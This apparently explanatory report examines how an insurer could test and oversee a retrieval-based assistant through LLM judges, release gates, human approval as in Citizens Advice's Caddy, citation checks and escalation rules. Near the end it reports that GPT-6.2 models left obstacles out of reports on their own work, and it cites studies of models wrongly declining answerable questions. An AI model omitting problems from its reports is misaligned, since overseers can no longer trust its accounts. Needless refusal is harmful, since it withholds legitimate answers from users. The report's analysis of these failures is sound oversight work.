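If an expert needs three minutes per answer, marking 430 answers takes more than 21 hours, and marking another 1,200 takes 60 hours. Many organisations therefore use a model to judge answers, which works well only if the model can tell good answers from bad ones.

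In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) tested two judges on 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets. The judges scored how well the supplied documents supported each answer. The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good answer higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

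The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.603, and the stronger one, GPT-4o, scored 0.783. The ratings GPT-4.1 nano gave were always in the right format and came with plausible explanations, so nothing in its output revealed how bad it was. GPT-4o's score varied by dataset, from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88. The low score on contracts is discouraging for an insurer because its policies are contracts.

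Both judges are old models, released in 2025 and 2024. Newer ones do better, though the studies use different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as judges. They changed a fact in the source passages, had models answer from the altered text, and had the judges compare the answers with the original. The judges caught 85% of the answers that repeated the false fact, but only 67% of those that gave both the true and the false version. At the insurer, an answer that mentions both the 30-day and the 60-day limit without saying which applies could easily get past such a judge.

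Selvam and Ghosh found no sign that judges generally missed more errors in answers from their own model, despite the common worry that models are lenient with their own answers. A reviewer also examined 25 cases in which a judge seemed to have raised a false alarm, and none clearly was one. Most were real mistakes that the researchers had not planted. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate among such cases could still be as high as 12%.

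The 85% may be too optimistic for ordinary mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared errors that a model made on request with errors that models made naturally. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.83 on the requested errors and 0.62 to 0.69 on the natural ones. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching errors and penalises false alarms. On one of the natural sets, the judge also did worse when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters. This judge is old too, but newer ones may well have the same difficulty with natural errors. The errors in Selvam and Ghosh's test fall between the two kinds, because the models answered normally but from altered passages.

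Judges match human scores more closely on some criteria than on others. In the exam study by Farinas and colleagues, a GPT-5.4 judge's average score for groundedness was within 0.04 points of the human average, but its average for correctness was higher, at 1.44 out of 2 compared with 1.24. Correctness was also harder for people to score. All three agreed on 56% of the answers, compared with 90% for groundedness. On completeness, *PULSAR* (2026) found strong agreement between a judge and three experts, but the experts re-scored answers to only 15 questions.

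Some disagreement between AI judges and human reviewers is unavoidable because experts also disagree with each other. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge gave the same score as one analyst 80% of the time, a second 75% and a stricter third 63%. The analysts matched one another about as often. Agreement is higher when the categories are simple. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), judges sorted answers into correct, incorrect and declined, and recent models agreed with people 91% to 94% of the time.

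Judges do much worse when they give one overall score to a long piece of work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted single faults in the reports and working steps of AI research agents. Even the best judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the original above the faulty copy less than 55% of the time. Equal scores counted as failures, so many judges may not have noticed any difference. The insurer's answers are much shorter, but its judge should still get narrow questions such as "Does the answer mention the exception for customers who have sold their home?" In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), replacing a general question with one about faithfulness to the source raised a detector's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88 on a set of RAG answers.

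The insurer has to test the judge on answers from its own assistant, whatever the published results. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 answers that two people have marked independently before a judge can influence a release decision. At least 30% must be good and at least 30% bad, and some should be borderline. The insurer must repeat this test whenever it changes the judge model, because the old results may not apply to the new model.

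*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) describes further checks, in which the researchers compared their judge with people and with two other judges. For answers such as numbers and dates, they also compared it with software that applies fixed rules. The insurer could use such rules to check payment limits, because that check needs no judgement.

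An imperfect judge also increases the number of questions needed. Suppose it catches 85% of wrong answers and wrongly fails 5% of correct ones. An assistant with 10% wrong answers will appear to have 13%, and one with 5% will appear to have 9%. The measured fall shrinks from five points to four, and random variation grows. By the same calculation as before, the insurer would need about 960 questions per version instead of 430. Having the judge mark 960 answers is usually still cheaper than having people mark 430, but people should mark the high-harm answers, where one missed error matters most.

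### How the AGO gate decides

Somebody still has to turn the scores into a decision. The AGO AI Quality Gate, which Zeloni and colleagues described in October 2026, is a system for doing this. An Italian IT company uses it to assess its clients' RAG assistants. The gate has four possible outcomes:

- **Promote:** the version can go live.
- **Manual review:** a person has to examine failed or missing results before deciding.
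- **Block:** the version cannot go live, for example because an answer revealed personal data or relied on the wrong version of a document.
- **Not evaluable:** there are no results to judge.

The software first gives each answer one of these outcomes. One blocked answer blocks the whole version. If no answer is blocked but some need review or could not be evaluated, the version goes to manual review, unless no answer could be evaluated. This prevents a common mistake in automated testing, which is to leave an answer out of the average when the judge fails to return a score. At the insurer, such an average could look excellent because the hardest questions were missing from it.

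The gate also compares the new version with the old one, using what statisticians call a beta-binomial model:

1. Before the test, the software treats every possible pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.
2. After k passes in n questions, it describes the plausible pass rates with a bell-like curve called a beta distribution, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. More questions make the curve narrower.
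3. It does this separately for each category of question and combines the categories, weighted by their share of the test or by other weights that the organisation chooses.
4. It draws many random pass rates for the old and new versions from these curves.
5. It counts how often the new version's rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. This share is the estimated probability of a meaningful decline.

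By default, a probability of 80% or more blocks the release, and a probability from 50% to 80% sends it to manual review. A stricter setting starts manual review at 40%. The table shows what would happen at the insurer if the old version passed 190 of 200 questions and all the questions were in one category.

| New version passes | Probability of a decline of more than three points | Default setting | Stricter setting |
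|---|---|---|---|
| 185 of 200 | 41% | Promote | Manual review |
| 180 of 200 | 77% | Manual review | Manual review |
| 175 of 200 | 94% | Block | Block |

The result of this comparison doesn't lift a block. A new version that reveals a customer's health details stays blocked even if it passes more questions than the old one.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the statistical part with simulated results, so they knew which versions were worse. They compared it with a simple rule that releases a new version unless its measured pass rate is more than three points below the old one's. In 1,000 simulated tests with 200 questions and a true drop of five points in the pass rate, the simple rule released the worse version 29.3% of the time, and AGO with the stricter setting released it 22.2% of the time.

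But AGO raised more false alarms than the simple rule. When the two versions were equally good, AGO held back the new one 23.8% of the time and the simple rule 17.9%. If the insurer makes 50 changes a year that do not affect quality, AGO would stop about 12 of them and the simple rule about nine. AGO did much worse on small tests. With 20 questions, it released 33% of the worse versions and held back almost half of the equally good ones.

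The stricter threshold probably explains most of AGO's advantage. With the default setting, AGO released between 29.8% and 43.9% of worse versions, depending on the number of questions, which was sometimes no better than the simple rule. Making the simple rule stricter should have a similar effect, because both methods rely mainly on the same measured difference. By a rough calculation, if the simple rule allowed a fall of only two points, it would release about 21% of the worse versions and hold back about 26% of the unchanged ones. The AGO comparison also treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, so giving both versions the same questions does not improve it.

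AGO blocked 36.2% of the worse versions and sent 41.6% to manual review, where the result depends on whether a person finds the problem.

The rule that one blocked answer blocks the whole version can be too strict for a large test. Suppose the insurer applied it to any mistake in the 1,200 answers to high-harm questions. Even if only 0.5% of answers were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 99.8%, so almost no version would go live. The insurer could reserve automatic blocks for serious failures, such as revealing personal data. For other high-harm mistakes, an expert could compare how often the old and new versions make the same mistake, and block the release if the new one makes it more often.

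## Approving each answer before it is used

A version that passes its release test will still answer some real questions wrongly. To stop those answers, someone has to read each answer before the person who asked sees it. Citizens Advice, a network of local charities in England and Wales that helps people with problems such as benefits, debt and housing, built an assistant called Caddy around this check. Its branch in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford made the first version, and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit, helped develop it for wider use.

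### How a supervisor checks Caddy's drafts

Before Caddy, a trainee adviser with a difficult question sent a chat message to a supervisor and waited for advice. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* explains that demand grew while experienced supervisors were in short supply, so clients waited longer. With Caddy, the assistant does the research and the supervisor checks it:

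1. The adviser types a question about the client's problem into the chat software that the office already uses.
2. Caddy searches two trusted sources, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can edit it or add context, and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
4. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it along with any additions. If not, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.
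5. The adviser explains the answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

At an event in March 2025, someone asked Stuart Pearson, the branch's head of innovation, whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money would be better spent on training. According to *Building Caddy*, a summary by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Pearson replied that the step is a crucial safeguard where accuracy matters most. Organisations that give immigration advice also need accreditation, and Pearson argued that Caddy met this requirement because a supervisor from an accredited organisation validated every answer.

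The supervisor can check an answer only against the question the adviser typed. Caddy gave worse answers to vague or incomplete questions, and a supervisor may not notice what is missing. If an adviser asks about a benefit without mentioning that the client lives with a partner, the supervisor can approve an answer that is correct for the question as typed but wrong for the client.

*Seeing the System*, Macleod and Austin's study of Caddy, says that for their approval to be meaningful, reviewers need to see the sources and their dates, understand the system's limits, be able to reject an answer or escalate a doubt, and leave a record of what they saw and did. Without these, a reviewer takes responsibility for answers she can't control. For the burst-pipe question, the insurer's reviewer would also need the customer's policy record.

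### What the trial found

The first results came from a randomised controlled trial comparing advisers with and without Caddy. i.AI's *Caddy* reports that 80% of drafts were good enough for supervisors to pass on without revision, and that approved answers took about four minutes to arrive. The trial covered more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

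The results are encouraging, but i.AI does not appear to have published a full evaluation. The summaries leave out how many advisers took part and how confident the control group was, so the doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or a much more impressive one from 45% to 90%. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a fluent wrong answer can make an adviser confident.

The sources disagree about how long answers used to take. Stanford Law School reports a fall from ten minutes to four and calls it 50%, although it is 60%. Baker (2025), in the Sky News report *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half*, says the average length of a phone call fell from eight minutes to four. The two sources can hardly be describing the same calls, since an adviser who waited four minutes for an answer would have no time left to talk to the client. The size of the saving is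 therefore uncertain, though all the accounts put it at half or more.

### Why approval is not a measure of correctness

The 80% is the rate at which supervisors approved drafts, but Stanford Law School treats it as an accuracy rate and asks where the "20% inaccuracy" came from. A supervisor may rewrite a correct draft because it is too long, or approve a wrong one because she is busy or shares the mistake. Here are two invented sets of 100 drafts that would both give an approval rate of 80%.

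| | Good assistant, careful supervisors | Weaker assistant, hurried supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 90 | 70 |
| Correct drafts approved unchanged | 78 | 66 |
| Wrong drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong drafts approved unchanged | 2 | 14 |
| All drafts approved unchanged | 80 | 80 |
| Share of approved drafts that are wrong | 2.5% | 17.5% |

A client would be seven times as likely to get a wrong answer in the second case. Approval rates can rise as supervision gets worse, because a supervisor who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%.

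To tell the two cases apart, the organisation needs a second judgement. It could ask experts to check a random sample of drafts, including approved ones, against the sources without knowing what the supervisor decided. The experts would need more time than the supervisor had, or they would make the same mistakes.

### What had changed by 2026

i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, which describes the position in 2026, reports that over 40 local offices use Caddy and more than 70 are waiting for it. Advisers give it a 90% approval rating. This measures what advisers think of the tool, so it does not mean that supervisors now approve 90% of drafts instead of 80%.

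The rule on supervision seems to have changed as well. During the pilot, a supervisor had to review every answer. Stanford Law School reported that some advisers complained about the wait and wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that the team was exploring this for experienced advisers. i.AI now says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed". Macleod and Austin, one of whom is affiliated with the branch that built Caddy, write that in AI-supported advice generally, "supervisors review exceptions" and "advisers authorise outputs". This fits a move to partial review, but neither source specifies which answers Caddy sends to a supervisor.

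If supervisors now check only some answers, the trial results may not apply to the rest. Confidence doubled among advisers who knew that a supervisor had approved the answers they were reading. Pearson's argument about immigration advice also depends on a supervisor validating each answer, so answers to immigration questions would presumably still need that check.

### What happened when the Home Office checked every summary

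When it piloted its asylum interview summaries, the tool at the centre of the legal dispute described earlier, the Home Office also had technical specialists read every summary first. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to the department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way, without a summary.

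Even after this, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this probably means six people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 42%. Their doubts are understandable. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript, which can be 50 pages long, or trust a check she had not seen.

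The time specialists spend checking summaries also matters. Caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster with summaries, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review takes about 72 minutes without one. The evaluation gives no figure for how long the specialists took. If they had to read each transcript at the same speed, checking a summary would take about three times as much time as the summary saved.

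The Home Office pilot is a poor guide to full-scale use because specialists removed the summaries they found to be faulty before caseworkers used the rest. The Home Office found no sign that the tool affected the quality of decisions under those conditions. Open Rights Group reported that experts checked only 0.3% of summaries after the wider rollout. At the pilot's error rate, about one summary in eleven would then reach caseworkers with a fault that the specialists would have caught.

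### What it costs to review every answer

If the insurer has reviewers approve all 6,000 of its daily answers and each review takes three minutes, the work takes 300 hours a day. The insurer would need about 43 reviewers, each reviewing answers for seven hours a day.

Three minutes seems realistic for a short answer. Caddy's four minutes include drafting the answer, waiting for a supervisor and checking it. Letters take longer to read, but they often need few changes. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) describes two pilots at National Debtline, a British debt advice service, in which AI drafted more than 500 letters summarising the advice clients had received. Over 45% were ready to send, and another 47% needed edits that took less than two to three minutes. These times appear to exclude reading the letters.

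Even 43 reviewers would be too few, because questions do not arrive evenly. Over a ten-hour day, an average of 30 of them would be on duty, and they could review 600 answers an hour, which is exactly the average number of questions. In a busy hour with 900 questions, 300 answers would still be waiting at the end, and the next agent to ask would wait half an hour.

Approval takes up even more of the agents' time than of the reviewers'. If every approved answer takes four minutes to arrive, agents spend 400 hours a day waiting, which is the working time of 57 people. Citizens Advice could accept this delay because its advisers had previously waited even longer for supervisors. The insurer's agents would otherwise get an answer within seconds, so the same gate would slow them down.

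### Reviewing only the riskiest 5%

The insurer could instead have people approve only the answers to its high-risk questions. If these make up 5% of the total, reviewers have 300 answers a day to read. The table assumes that 5% of answers are wrong in every group and that a reviewer costs £20 an hour.

| | Review every answer | Review the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed per day | 6,000 | 300 |
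| Reviewing time | 300 hours | 15 hours |
| Minimum number of reviewers | 43 | 3 |
| Cost per day | £6,000 | £300 |
| Wrong answers that reach a reviewer | 300 | 15 |
| Wrong answers that nobody reviews | 0 | 285 |

If reviewers catch half of the wrong answers they see, each one caught costs £40 under either plan. That is well worth spending to catch a mistake about a burst pipe that costs thousands of pounds to repair, but it makes little sense for a £40 refund. The other 285 wrong answers still reach agents, so the insurer has to rely on its other gates to keep them rare and fairly harmless.

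Having more than three reviewers would also be sensible, to keep waits short. The 300 answers arrive at a rate of 30 an hour, and each hour's answers take one and a half hours to review. By a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and review times vary widely, an answer would wait about four minutes on average for its review to start with two reviewers on duty, and half a minute with three. Keeping three people on duty for ten hours takes five staff, still far fewer than 43.

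Finding the high-risk 5% of questions is harder. Software could sort questions by subject, or a language model could judge their risk, but either will make mistakes. If it recognises 90% of high-risk questions and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it sends reviewers 270 high-risk answers and lets 30 through unreviewed. It also sends them 285 answers they did not need to see, which nearly doubles their work. If half of their queue is harmless, reviewers may start to read the rest less carefully.

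Reviewing every answer makes more sense when there are few answers and nobody is waiting on the phone. The insurer might send 40 claim rejection letters a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take less than seven hours, and customers would not notice the delay.

### Keeping a bank of approved answers

Approving an answer once and reusing it also reduces the work. According to Stanford Law School, Citizens Advice hoped to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and perhaps later to offer some of them to the public through a chatbot. Pearson told SCVO that the plan was to automate responses that had proved consistently correct.

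This could save a lot of review time. Suppose 200 published answers would cover 40% of the insurer's questions, or 2,400 a day. If an expert and an approver each spend half an hour on every answer, approving all 200 takes 200 hours, compared with 300 hours to review a single day's answers one by one.

Published answers go out of date, for example when British benefit rates change in April. Each answer therefore needs an owner, as a knowledge source does, and an expiry date, after which the software withdraws it unless the owner renews it. The entry for the burst-pipe answer could look like this.

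| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the policy cover a burst pipe if the customer has been away for six weeks? |
| Approved answer | Yes. The policy covers water damage until the home has been empty for 60 days |
| Applies to | Home policies on the 2026 wording |
| Does not apply to | Policies on the 2024 wording, which have a 30-day limit |
| Source | The clause on empty homes in the 2026 wording |
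| Owner | Head of home policies |
| Approver | A claims expert who did not write the answer |
| Expires | In six months, or as soon as the source clause changes |

Pharmaceutical companies have long worked in a similar way. Doctors and pharmacists ask them questions that a medicine's leaflet doesn't answer, such as whether a patient who can't swallow a tablet may crush it. A company's medical information staff typically look for a standard response that medical reviewers, and often legal or regulatory reviewers, have already approved. If none fits, they write an individual answer.

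The important difference is who chooses the text. At a pharmaceutical company, someone with scientific training usually chooses it after reading the whole enquiry, and can ask for more details. She may also notice that a doctor asking about crushing tablets has mentioned a patient's rash, which the company has to record as a possible side effect. The insurer would want software to choose the answer in a second or two while the customer is on the line.

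### How a correct answer gets matched to the wrong question

The software can search the stored questions the same way it searches for passages, and use the stored answer if the agent's question is similar enough. However, questions with almost the same wording can need opposite answers.

| What the agent types | The customer's situation | Why the stored answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Away 10 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?" | She has a 2026 policy | Her home was empty for 70 days, which is over the limit |
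| "Away 6 weeks, pipe burst next door, is she covered?" | She has a 2026 policy | A different clause covers water from a neighbour's home |
| "Away 6 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?" | She has a 2024 policy | Her limit is 30 days |

A stricter similarity threshold might exclude the neighbour's pipe, but it would also exclude harmless rewordings, so agents would get fewer approved answers. No threshold can fix the last example, because the agent's words match the stored question and the fact that decides the answer is in the customer's record.

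If the software chooses the wrong text for 2% of the 2,400 questions, agents get 48 wrong answers a day. These may be more dangerous than ordinary mistakes because each is labeled as approved by an expert.

The insurer should therefore have the approver review the conditions along with the text. Before showing the burst-pipe answer, the software would check the policy year in the customer's record and ask how many days the home had been empty. If it could not confirm both, the assistant would write an ordinary answer without the label. The agent should also see the question the stored answer was written for, so she can spot a bad match. In the release test, the insurer can include near misses like those in the table and count how often the software wrongly uses a stored answer.

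### How software can check the citations in every answer

Even with published answers and human reviewers, thousands of answers a day would go unchecked. Software can check all of them if the check is simple. After the Bloomberg pilot, Kabra and colleagues built a system called EvidenT to deal with the invented links and unsupported citations described earlier. They also wanted to help readers who struggled to find the relevant passage even when the assistant cited the right document.

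EvidenT asks the model for its evidence before it asks for an answer. It works as follows:

1. The model copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents and gives the web address of each.
2. Software divides each passage into overlapping runs of five words and calculates what share of them also appear in the cited document.
3. If the share is above 70%, the software keeps the passage. If it is lower but not zero, the software keeps only the part that matches.
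4. If nothing matches, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents. It corrects the link if more than 70% of the runs match one of them, and otherwise deletes the passage.
5. The model writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites a source for each sentence.

When the reader clicks a citation, the document opens with the exact words highlighted. This would have helped the Home Office's caseworkers, who had no references. It could also shorten reviews, since a reviewer may spend much of the three minutes finding the right clause.

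The researchers used two of Meta's Llama models to test EvidenT on about 500 questions from the pilot. They compared it with an ordinary prompt that asked for citations and with a prompt that required a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Answers with an invented link (small model / large model) | Answers citing at least one source that experts had chosen (small model / large model) |
|---|---|---|
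| Ordinary prompt | 31% / 18% | 52% / 73% |
| Citation required after every sentence | 54% / 23% | 47% / 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% / 0% | 77% / 93% |

Requiring more citations made the small model invent links in more of its answers, so a strict-sounding instruction can backfire. EvidenT invented no links in about 500 questions, which puts its highest plausible rate at 0.6% by the rule of three. The average answer took 12 seconds instead of ten, a modest increase.

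Kabra and colleagues call the last column "groundedness", but an answer passes if it cites one suitable document, even if another sentence in it has no support.

Bloomberg then used the system for five months with more than 200 employees. Its answers got 28% more positive feedback, in relative terms, than those of the earlier assistant. The researchers warn that other factors, including the screen design and the mix of users, could have affected this result.

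### What matching words cannot prove

A word check can confirm that a passage comes from a document, but not that the document applies to the customer. If the search returns only the 2024 policy wording, the model can copy its 30-day clause exactly. EvidenT then keeps the passage because every run of five words matches, and the agent tells a customer with a 2026 policy that she is not covered. Highlighting the clause may make the mistake more convincing.

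The check can also miss a wrong number. Suppose the document contains the sentence "We cover water damage until the home has been empty for 60 days", and the model copies it with "30" in place of "60". The sentence has 13 words and so nine runs of five. Only two runs include the number, so the other seven still match, and 78% is above the threshold. A single changed word can affect at most five runs, so any passage of 21 words or more would pass with one word wrong. Models seldom make this kind of copying error, but it could be costly at an insurer. A simple extra rule that every number in a passage must match the source exactly would catch it.

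Missing conditions, like the refund exception omitted because of the instruction to "be brief", are harder to detect. EvidenT can even cause such an omission, because when it trims a passage to the part that matches, it may remove a condition that the model had paraphrased.

The word check happens before the model writes the final answer, so the model can also introduce an error at that step. Kabra and colleagues compared the results with the cited documents afterwards. About 98% of EvidenT's ten-word sequences appeared in those documents, compared with roughly 30% for the two prompts. But their description suggests that EvidenT's figure includes the copied passages as well as the finished sentences, which would inflate it.

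An answer that stays this close to its source can be hard to use. The researchers do not recommend EvidenT for work that needs a lot of paraphrasing, and an agent with a customer on the phone often needs a paraphrase. "You're covered, because your home was empty for less than 60 days" is more useful to her than the clause itself, but it shares hardly any five-word runs with the policy. A word check would therefore treat most of the sentence as unsupported, although a reviewer would see at once that it agrees with the clause.

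## Rules for passing a question to a person

Escalation means passing a question, a doubtful answer or a reported error to a person with more authority or knowledge. The insurer needs rules for two situations. The first is when an agent has a question that the assistant should not answer alone. Someone at the policy helpdesk can deal with it before any harm occurs. The second is when someone reports that an answer was wrong. Other agents may have received the same answer, so the insurer also has to stop the assistant from repeating it and find the customers who heard it.

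### Five reasons to involve a person

| Trigger | Example | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant source | "Is drone damage covered?" | Software, from the search results or the assistant's reply |
| Conflicting sources | Two current documents give different limits for the same policy | Software, preferably before both documents enter the index |
| Listed topic | The policyholder has died, or the customer threatens to sue | Software if the agent types it, otherwise the agent |
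| Signs of a vulnerable customer | The customer with the burst pipe is 84, alone and without heating | The agent |
| Request for an exception | "She's two days over the limit because she was in hospital. Can we still pay?" | The agent |

A vulnerable customer is someone whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement or debt, make harm more likely. Software can rarely detect this because it receives only what the agent types. For example, the question "Customer away 6 weeks, pipe burst, is she covered?" doesn't mention the customer's age or that her house is cold.

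Requests for an exception are easy to miss because the assistant can answer them correctly. If it replies that the limit is 60 days and the home was empty for 62, the answer is grounded and complete. But the agent may then end the call before anyone with the power to waive the limit has heard about the hospital.

Relying on the model to recognise conflicts between documents is risky, since the best model that Miao and colleagues tested recognised fewer than half of them. An agent will also miss a conflict if the answer mentions only one of the two documents.

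Software also needs somewhere to send a question it can't answer. DSIT instructed its Ask Ops prototype to reply "No answer found" when the documents contained no answer, and to reject questions unrelated to internal guidance, such as those about football scores. Employees could then reword the question or open the documents themselves, but DSIT doesn't describe a step for passing an unanswered question to a colleague. At the insurer, the "not found" reply should include a button that sends the question to the helpdesk, so the agent doesn't have to retype it.

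### How often assistants decline when they should

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models decline questions whose answers are not in their sources. They gave 27 models access to the wiki for the video game Minecraft as of 31 March 2025. They asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented only later, and 700 that the old pages could answer. In the basic set-up, where software retrieved five passages for each question, the models on average correctly declined 56.4% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 97.3% of the answerable ones.

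Suppose the insurer's assistant did equally well, and 200 of its 6,000 daily questions had no answer in the documents. It would decline 113 of those and answer the other 87. It would also decline 157 of the 5,800 questions whose answers are in the documents. Agents would see 270 "not found" replies a day, and more than half of them would be unnecessary.

Some of the wrong replies in the study denied that a real item existed. Asked how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides, one model replied that the game had no such item. Another, answering without retrieval, made up a figure of 8. The correct number is 4. The insurer would have the same problem if it launched bicycle cover on Monday and added the document to the index on Thursday. "We do not offer bicycle cover" looks like an ordinary answer, so neither the software nor the agent has a reason to escalate it. The release test should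 include a few questions about real products whose documents the engineers have temporarily removed.

A better model may not solve this. Larger models answered more accurately, but Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between how often a model correctly declined to answer and either its size or its release date. Improving the search can make the problem worse. When the researchers added software that rewrote each question and re-ranked the passages, all 12 models they tested declined correctly less often. Models seem more likely to answer when they are given related passages, even if the decisive fact is missing.

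Strict instructions have the opposite effect. A prompt instructing models to answer only from the supplied passages made them decline many answerable questions. The insurer's prompt contains a similar instruction, so its assistant may decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable, than these averages suggest.

### Choosing a confidence cut-off

The insurer can also have software give every draft answer a confidence score and send any draft below a cut-off to the helpdesk. *SURE-RAG* (2026) defines the two quantities that this changes:

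- Coverage is the number of questions answered at or above the cut-off, divided by the number of all questions.
- Risk is the share of those answers that the evidence does not support.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues that neither coverage nor accuracy on the answered questions is enough by itself. The release test counts wrong refusals for the same reason.

In this invented example, the insurer drafts 6,000 answers a day, of which 300 are wrong. The measure of risk is errors of any kind.

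| Cut-off | Answers shown to agents | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Risk | Sent to the helpdesk | Correct drafts among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 100% | 300 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5,600 | 93% | 160 | 2.9% | 400 | 260 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 83% | 70 | 1.4% | 1,000 | 770 |
| 0.9 | 4,000 | 67% | 30 | 0.8% | 2,000 | 1,730 |

Each increase in the cut-off costs more and stops fewer wrong answers. If a helpdesk employee costs £20 an hour and needs five minutes per question, each question costs £1.67. A cut-off of 0.6 stops 140 wrong answers at about £5 each. Raising it to 0.8 stops another 90 at £11 each, and raising it to 0.9 stops 40 more at £42 each. For a £40 refund, the cut-off is worth raising to 0.8 but not to 0.9. These figures assume that the helpdesk is always right and leave out the waiting agent's time, which would roughly double the costs. A question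 about a flooded house justifies a much higher cut-off than one about a refund, so the insurer should set a separate cut-off for each risk level.

The calculation works only if low scores go to wrong answers. *AB-RAG* (2026) tested this by comparing how often answers above and below a confidence cut-off exactly matched a reference answer. With one model, 57.6% of high-confidence answers to trivia questions matched, but none of the 61 low-confidence ones did. With a mid-sized Llama model, the figures were 51.6% and 22.2%. A small Qwen model had only one answer below the cut-off, so the software would have let almost every answer through.

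On one set of multi-step questions, only 36.5% of high-confidence answers matched the reference. The true share of correct answers is probably higher, because exact matching fails some of them for their wording, but the paper's conclusion that high-confidence answers are usually right is too generous. The results better support using low scores as a warning than trusting high ones. The insurer should choose its cut-offs using answers that its own experts have marked, and recheck the cut-offs whenever the model changes.

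Engineers can calculate a score before the model writes anything. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses the search scores to predict whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. If they probably don't, the insurer could send the question to the helpdesk without waiting for a draft. But a relevant passage may still not settle the question, so *SURE-RAG* also counts partial evidence and unresolved conflicts as insufficient.

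A score of this kind is unlikely to catch the burst-pipe mistake, because the 2024 wording fully supports the wrong answer. *Never the Number* (2026) describes a design in which the system's structure determines when it declines to answer, without relying on a confidence estimate. The system answers fewer questions as a result. The insurer could apply this idea by extending the policy-year check on its published answers to every answer about cover. If the year were missing from the customer's record, the agent would have to find it or call the helpdesk, even if the model's confidence score was high.

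### Why the assistant's own report is weak evidence

One option is to have the model decide when to pass a question to a person. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* proposes having the model list the information an answer requires, rate how well each item is supported, and decline to answer if the support is too weak. For the burst pipe, this might show that the policy year is missing.

Self-assessment can also make models worse at declining. In another part of their experiment, Thakur and colleagues let the models judge whether the passages were sufficient and ask for up to two more rounds of search. Correct declining fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The additional passages may partly explain the drop, because supplying ten passages at once instead of five also made models less likely to decline.

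Models sometimes fail to report problems they encounter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the models otherwise did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so good overall results do not rule out this fault. The two tests covered reports on completed work, so they do not show how often an assistant would leave out an obstacle when answering a short question.

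If the model's answer includes a note that the claims manual couldn't be found, the insurer should look into it. Because the absence of a reported problem proves very little, the software around the model should keep its own record of failed searches and files that would not open, and display a warning above the answer whenever a required source is missing.

### A one-page rule for reported errors

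A call-centre agent has no time to read a long procedure, so the rule for wrong answers has to fit on one page. The insurer's rule could read as follows.

**If an answer looks wrong, press "Report" and say why in one line. You do not need proof.**

| Level | What it means | Example | Who replies | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Someone may be unsafe, have nowhere to stay or lose thousands of pounds, or the assistant has revealed personal data | A customer with a flooded house hears that she has no cover | Duty claims manager, by phone | 2 minutes |
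| Serious | A customer may lose money, but we can put it right | We refuse a refund to someone who has sold her home | Policy helpdesk | 15 minutes |
| Minor | Nobody loses anything | A link does not work | Document owner | 3 working days |

1. If you are unsure of the level, choose the higher one.
2. Tell the customer: "I need to check this before I give you an answer. Would you like to hold, or shall I call you back by four o'clock?" Do not read out the doubtful answer. If there is danger, deal with that first.
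3. Anyone on the helpdesk may withdraw a document or a published answer. The duty claims manager may switch off a topic or the whole assistant. Neither needs permission.
4. The duty claims manager must switch off the whole assistant if it reveals personal data, or if nobody has found the cause of an urgent error within 30 minutes.
5. Two people must approve switching anything back on.
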